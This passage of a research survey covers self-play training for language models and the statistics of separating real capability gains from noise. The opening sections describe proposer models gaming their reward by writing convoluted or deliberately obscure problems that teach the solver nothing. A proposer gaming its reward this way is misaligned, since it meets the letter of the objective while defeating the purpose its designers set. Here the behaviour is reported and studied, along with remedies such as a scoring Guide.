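A proposer can also earn a high reward with problems that teach the solver nothing. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward for this when the solver is learning to use tools, because the reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether a problem would help it use tools better. The self-play paper on software agents argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer can do this in several ways, at least one of which applies to Absolute Zero.

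Absolute Zero's proposer could keep writing programs that teach the solver nothing useful, even though running them in Python ensures that every label is correct. For example, a program might scramble its input with arithmetic too long for the solver to follow, then return one of four values. A solver that can only guess would succeed about a quarter of the time, which is close to the success rate at which the proposer's reward is highest.

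Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this kind of exploitation in a run of about 200 rounds. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They wanted to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target problems, translated from existing maths collections. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a related but easier problem. The proposer received a higher reward for problems that the solver rarely solved, but none for problems that the solver never solved or for the easiest 30%.

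With this reward alone, the proposer began to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these statements, but they helped it little with the target problems. Lean checked every proof, so wrong labels can't explain why they helped so little.

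The remedy was a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the original model that scores each problem for clarity and relevance to its target. The proposer's reward is multiplied by that score. The Guide kept the length and form of the problems close to normal. The researchers read problems from a long test run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found, so its scores depend partly on human judgement.

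The Guide's effect on results was modest. A curve fitted to the run predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the fit is uncertain by about a percentage point. Both versions did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. When the proposer had neither a Guide nor a target, it still wrote many difficult problems, but these did not help the solver. The targets therefore seem to have mattered more than the Guide.

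Freezing the proposer also prevented the convoluted problems, but the solver soon mastered the problems the frozen proposer could write. The solver can also cause the proposer to stop learning. This happened under one training method when the solver's answers lost nearly all their variety, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case.

With the Guide and a solver that kept its variety, progress continued throughout the run. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per target. That count includes every target solved at any point, so it can't fall even if the model gets worse. Pass@8 on the targets, which can fall, also rose steadily. Bailey and colleagues' loop, which used Lean to check the proofs and outside problems to set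 the direction, improved for far longer than R-Zero or R-Diverse did.

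## Telling a lasting gain from noise

A change in average score shows only the difference between what a model gains and what it loses. If training lets a model solve 15 new problems out of 100 but makes it fail 10 that it used to solve, its accuracy rises by five points, just as it would if it had gained five and lost none. Researchers have therefore started to follow individual problems from round to round. But results on one problem are much noisier than an average over hundreds, so comparing two of them can show a change even when the model hasn't changed.

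Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured the size of this effect. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, with 256 maths problems per round, and put an untrained copy through the same tests. Any change in the untrained copy must be measurement error. They compared three sources of training data:

- STaR, which keeps the model's own solutions that reach the known answer
- majority voting, which keeps the model's own solutions that agree with the most common of eight answers
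- an outside teacher, the much larger gpt-oss-120b, whose correct solutions the model learns to imitate

The teacher isn't bootstrapping. It shows whether the tests can detect a new ability when a stronger model supplies one.

### Gains and losses behind an average

To look for lost abilities, the researchers chose 1,163 problems that the original model solved about half the time. After every round, they sampled 128 answers to each problem and counted it as solved if at least half were correct. A later round changed that verdict only if the success rate fell below about 41% for a solved problem or rose above about 59% for an unsolved one. These thresholds are two standard errors from one half, or ½ ± 2·√(1/(4·128)).

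| Training | Accuracy (%) | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 55.0 → 60.6 | 149 | 106 |
| Majority voting | 55.0 → 59.0 | 145 | 88 |
| None (median) | – | 10 | 8 |

STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model no longer solved 106 problems, about 15% of those it had solved at the start. On 58 of the 106, its success rate fell by more than 23.4 points, the largest change on any problem in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself.

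One lost problem was to find the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The original model answered correctly in 104 of 128 samples, and the model trained on majority votes in only 8. In the wrong answer the paper prints, the trained model still converts the number correctly but counts six ones instead of five. A majority vote over its new answers would reinforce the mistake.

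The researchers picked problems that the model could easily switch between solving and failing, so these counts don't show a typical rate of forgetting. In a test on 200 problems from MATH-500, most of which the model already solved reliably, the model trained with STaR solved two problems it had failed before and failed one it had solved.

### Changes in an untrained model

Many studies use a single greedy answer to judge whether a model can solve a problem. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model this way twice on the same 200 problems, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of them and gain the ability to solve six others. The 128-sample measure showed one loss and no gains.

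Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, though it should be deterministic. Servers process requests in batches, and the grouping affects the order in which they add numbers. This order changes the rounding and can therefore affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In one geometry problem, the two greedy answers were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged and ended at 180 and 120. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4, so batching caused most but not all of the noise.

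### One lucky sample in 128

Counting newly solved problems requires a rule for deciding which problems the model couldn't solve before. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) provides a common one. A problem counts as newly solved if the original model fails it in all k samples and the trained model solves it in at least one of k samples. The expansion rate is the share of problems that meet this condition.

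Xu and colleagues applied the rule to the untrained model on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. In the first run, all 128 of the model's samples were wrong on 25 problems. In the second, it solved seven of those 25, each in exactly one sample, for an apparent expansion rate of 28%.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q. The chance that it fails 128 times and then succeeds at least once in another 128 samples is

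(1 − q)¹²⁸ · [1 − (1 − q)¹²⁸].

This product peaks at 25% when each factor is one half, at a success rate of about 0.54%. For problems already listed as unsolved, only the second factor matters. It is 12% at a success rate of 0.1%, 27% at 0.25% and 47% at 0.5%. If all 25 problems had a success rate of about 1 in 390, we would expect seven apparent gains.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the effect. With 1,024 samples, as in MATH-Beyond, the maximum is still 25%, but it occurs at a success rate of about 0.07%. The errors don't cancel out either, because the rule doesn't count changes in the other direction. At least two AIME problems went from one or two correct samples to none between the same two runs, and neither change affected the expansion rate.

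One of the seven asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has a certain property. There are 15 divisors, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets. The untrained model usually divided by 32,767. In the second run, it used the right number once and got the correct answer. The model trained by the teacher solved this problem in 49 of 128 samples, yet the rule counts both results as the same kind of gain. (The paper attributes the failure to the denominator alone, but the failed answer it prints also has the wrong numerator.)

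Requiring two correct samples instead of one removes all seven false gains. But the researchers had evaluated the untrained model eleven times in total, which allows 110 ordered comparisons between pairs of evaluations. The table gives the average expansion rates for those comparisons. The majority-voting run trained the model on the AIME questions themselves, without their answers.

| Correct samples required | Untrained model | Majority voting | Teacher |
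|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

With one or two correct samples required, majority voting scored slightly below a model that had never trained.

### The pooled exact test

Xu and colleagues replaced the rule with Fisher's exact test, applied separately to each problem. They combined the eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 11 × 128 = 1,408 samples, then calculated how likely the trained model's result would be if training had made no difference.

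Suppose the baseline contains no correct samples and the trained model produces one. There are 1,536 samples in all, and 128 of them come from the trained model. If training had no effect, the correct sample could equally well be any of the 1,536, so the chance that it falls among those 128 is 128/1,536, or 8.3%. With two correct samples, the chance that both do is

(128/1,536) · (127/1,535) ≈ 0.7%.

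With three, it is about 0.06%. One lucky sample is therefore weak evidence, but two are fairly strong evidence because the baseline is much larger.

Testing 60 problems at the usual 5% level could produce several false positives. The researchers therefore used a false-discovery-rate procedure, which sets the cut-off so that on average at most about 5% of the detected improvements are false. To check the test, they took each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn, treated it as if it came from the trained model, and compared it with the rest. They detected no improvements in any of the eleven cases.

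The table shows how many AIME problems improved under this test, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them. Each method used about the same number of training solutions, drawn from the same set of non-AIME problems.

| Training | Accuracy change (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times in 1,408 (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, seed 0 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
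| Majority voting, seed 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority voting, seed 2 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Teacher, seed 0 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, seed 1 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, seed 2 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, the teacher improved 8 to 11 per run, while self-training (STaR) improved 0 to 2. Even after allowing for each method's overall gain, the teacher raised the odds of success on these problems 6.8 times as much as STaR did.

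The evidence is weaker on the ten problems the untrained model never solved. Across all runs, the teacher improved results on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35). The result supports a difference on rarely solved problems, but it doesn't settle whether either method let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The comparison is also inconclusive on the ten rarely or never solved problems from the 2026 exam, which was held after Qwen's training data was collected. The teacher improved results on six of those and self-training on two.

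The researchers also state that no self-trained model produced more than one correct sample on any of the ten never-solved problems. That conflicts with their results, which show an improvement on these problems for STaR and one majority-vote run. A single correct sample has a p-value of 8.3%, far too high to count as an improvement under their test.

The experiment covers one model, three rounds and about 270 training steps. The training problems were also much easier than AIME, so the model had little chance to practise at the limit of its ability. Methods in which the model writes harder problems as it improves might do better.

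### Repeating the training

The three majority-vote runs used the same method and data, yet their accuracy on AIME changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. They differed only in the training seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Xu and colleagues saw similar variation on 175 of the problems that the model originally solved about half the time:

| Seed | STaR gained | STaR lost | Majority voting gained | Majority voting lost |
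|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 29 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 18 | 24 |

STaR gained more than it lost with every seed, but majority voting did so only with the first. A study that used only that seed would have found that majority voting helps.

Ordinary error bars from a single run wouldn't show how much the results vary between seeds. When the researchers resampled the test problems from the first majority-vote run, the ratio of lost to gained problems had an interval of 0.46 to 0.79, but across the three seeds the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53.

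The researchers also used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. On AIME, all three runs ended in endless repetition after one, two or three updates. In one run, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of unfinished answers on AIME rose from 47% to 96%. A model can therefore be breaking down even when its training labels are accurate.

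### Does training add abilities?

Expansion rates are part of a wider dispute over whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Most research on this question uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which is a more favourable case than rewarding the model's own votes or confidence.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with a few samples, but with tens or hundreds of samples the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table follows one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 competition problems that weren't in its training set.

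| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell only a little. Between steps 150 and 450, single-answer accuracy rose by three more points, while pass@256 fell by more than four.

Hard problems benefit little partly because GRPO provides no training signal when every sampled answer to a problem fails. With eight samples and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. Training on easier problems can also make correct solutions to hard problems less likely.

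Results at large k can also mislead, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns about this for tasks with few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and five of six AIME problems, not counting one unclear case. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

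The original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 AIME 2024 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those and no others. Without a repeat test of the original model, chance can't be ruled out as the cause of some of the four losses. A problem that a model solves on average once in 1,024 attempts goes unsolved in 37% of runs of 1,024 samples. Chance is less likely to explain the decline in pass@256, which continued throughout training and amounted to about 43 problems.

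Lower variety in the trained model's answers explains only part of the crossover. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the original's, its pass@k improved but stayed below the original's. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat the original at every k, which agrees with the results for the outside teacher in *Phantom Gains*.

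The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original model couldn't solve the problem with any number of samples. No experiment can show this directly. Unless sampling is truncated, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so by this definition it can already solve any problem whose solution fits in its output. Claims that training expands a model's abilities therefore make sense only for a stated number of samples and length limit.

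### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) used repeated samples to study bootstrapping. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths, common-sense and programming tasks. After a first round of training on the datasets' own solutions, each model wrote 50 answers per training problem, which the researchers checked against reference answers. One method fine-tuned the model on the correct answers. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. A third alternated between the two.

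Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. For Mistral-7B, the researchers collected the test problems that a later model solved but the first-round model had failed. They then let the first-round model try each problem up to 64 times, and it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that training had mainly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce.

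The selection of problems makes this result look stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues identified the improved problems from single greedy answers, so the set probably includes some that the first model could often solve but happened to miss, and we would expect a high pass@64 on those. The test shows that most gains on these benchmarks required no new ability, but it can't rule out a new ability on a few hard problems.

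They call the overall pattern "self-improvement reversal" because other measures got worse as accuracy rose. Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied. When they trained on GSM8K and tested on harder algebra problems, fine-tuning on correct answers lowered accuracy. DPO raised it, but mostly on the easier problems. They measured this with

disparity = (accuracy on the easiest level − accuracy on the hardest) / accuracy on the easiest.

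If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on the easiest level and stays at 30% on the hardest, the disparity grows from 0.50 to 0.60 even though accuracy hasn't fallen on either level. A larger disparity alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse at hard problems.

### Studies that report expansion

Other experiments found improvements that sampling the original model more often did not match. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% at pass@128. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. If the 0% covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed on 12,800 samples, which implies an average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Chance can't explain a rise from there to 100%, but many small improvements could, such as getting better at each step of a five-step problem.

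The same paper describes an earlier study, ProRL, in which prolonged training expanded what a model could do on certain puzzles where it had started weak. This gain doesn't seem to carry over to all hard problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the ProRL model on competition maths problems chosen to be too hard for open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it did poorly even with 1,024 samples.

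In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, a task in which they could check every step. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers then rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter.

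On the two hardest of five levels, the original model solved no problems, even with 1,024 samples each, while the trained model solved them reliably with 16. The trained model had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and overtook the ordinary steps at around 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the gain.

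Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved faster at first and then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the levelling off to invalid steps in otherwise successful attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and three failures. Fine-tuning on the successes trains the model to copy that step. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the step's advantages sum to 1 − 3 = −2 and the step becomes less likely.

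This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures from known parts, but the set-up favours that result. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved some of them. A similar effect appeared in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, so it isn't limited to the small model.

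Several other reports of expansion depend on less demanding comparisons:

- *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after training than the original did with 16. This is a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts say little about what the original could do with hundreds.
- *PRISM* (2026) tracks programming problems that a model failed before reinforcement learning and finds that its success rate on them rose steadily. An untrained model would also solve some of them on a second test, but its rate wouldn't keep rising. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the model may have solved some of these problems occasionally from the start.
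- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three AIME problems that only its trained model solved, with 15 correct samples between them. An untrained control would show how many such problems to expect by chance.

Small samples can also make noise look like a loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing output distribution, but the test had 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one fewer problem solved.

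Outside help may be a more dependable way to expand what a model can do. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond their limit, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three maths benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

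*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes this dispute as still under active debate, though the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ordinary runs on familiar maths and code mostly sharpen abilities the model already has. The clearest expansion comes from long or staged training on tasks that can be checked reliably and have parts the model can combine. Neither result shows that a model can expand its abilities using only its own judgement.

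### What a claim of lasting improvement needs

Each of the following measurements guards against a particular error.

- **Repeated tests of the untrained model** show how much change to expect from noise. One repeat isn't enough. With four evaluations, Xu and colleagues could have estimated the false expansion rate for two correct samples at anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to stay within two points of their final estimate. A study that compares several methods can get these repeats cheaply by testing the original model afresh for each one.
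- **Many samples per problem** prevent a nearly tied token in one greedy answer from looking like a gained or lost ability. For problems the model rarely solves, a pooled baseline also prevents a single lucky sample from counting as a new ability.
- **Separate counts of gains and losses** reveal damage that an average hides. They require many problems near the model's limit. To detect the difference they had seen between STaR and majority voting in a pilot, Xu and colleagues needed about 249 changes per method, and the pilot's 112 problems produced only 24.
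- **Pass@k at both small and large k** helps to separate greater reliability from a wider range of solvable problems. It doesn't replace the separate counts, because, as *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out, a better pass@k doesn't prove that a model kept its earlier abilities.
- **The share of unfinished answers** keeps a change in length from looking like a change in ability. The teacher's long-winded style raised this share from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round, under a limit of 2,048 tokens. After three rounds, the model appeared to have lost 177 problems. Among finished answers, accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%, although these probably came from easier problems. Length can also create false gains if training merely teaches a model to finish in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a problem as new only if the original model finished all eight of its answers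 and got every one wrong. Eight is still a small number, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.
- **At least three training seeds**, scored on the same problems, prevent one lucky run from standing for the method.
- **Tests on other tasks** can reveal damage outside the training area, but they must be large enough. With ten harmful requests, STaR seemed to make the model refuse ten points less often. With 50 requests, three repeats of the test showed falls of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points.
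- **Results after every round, including rounds past the peak,** show whether a gain persists. On the 1,163 problems, majority voting reached 60.5% after two rounds and fell to 59.0% after the third, while the number of lost problems rose from 59 to 88. Stopping after the second round would have made the method look better and left the decline unseen.
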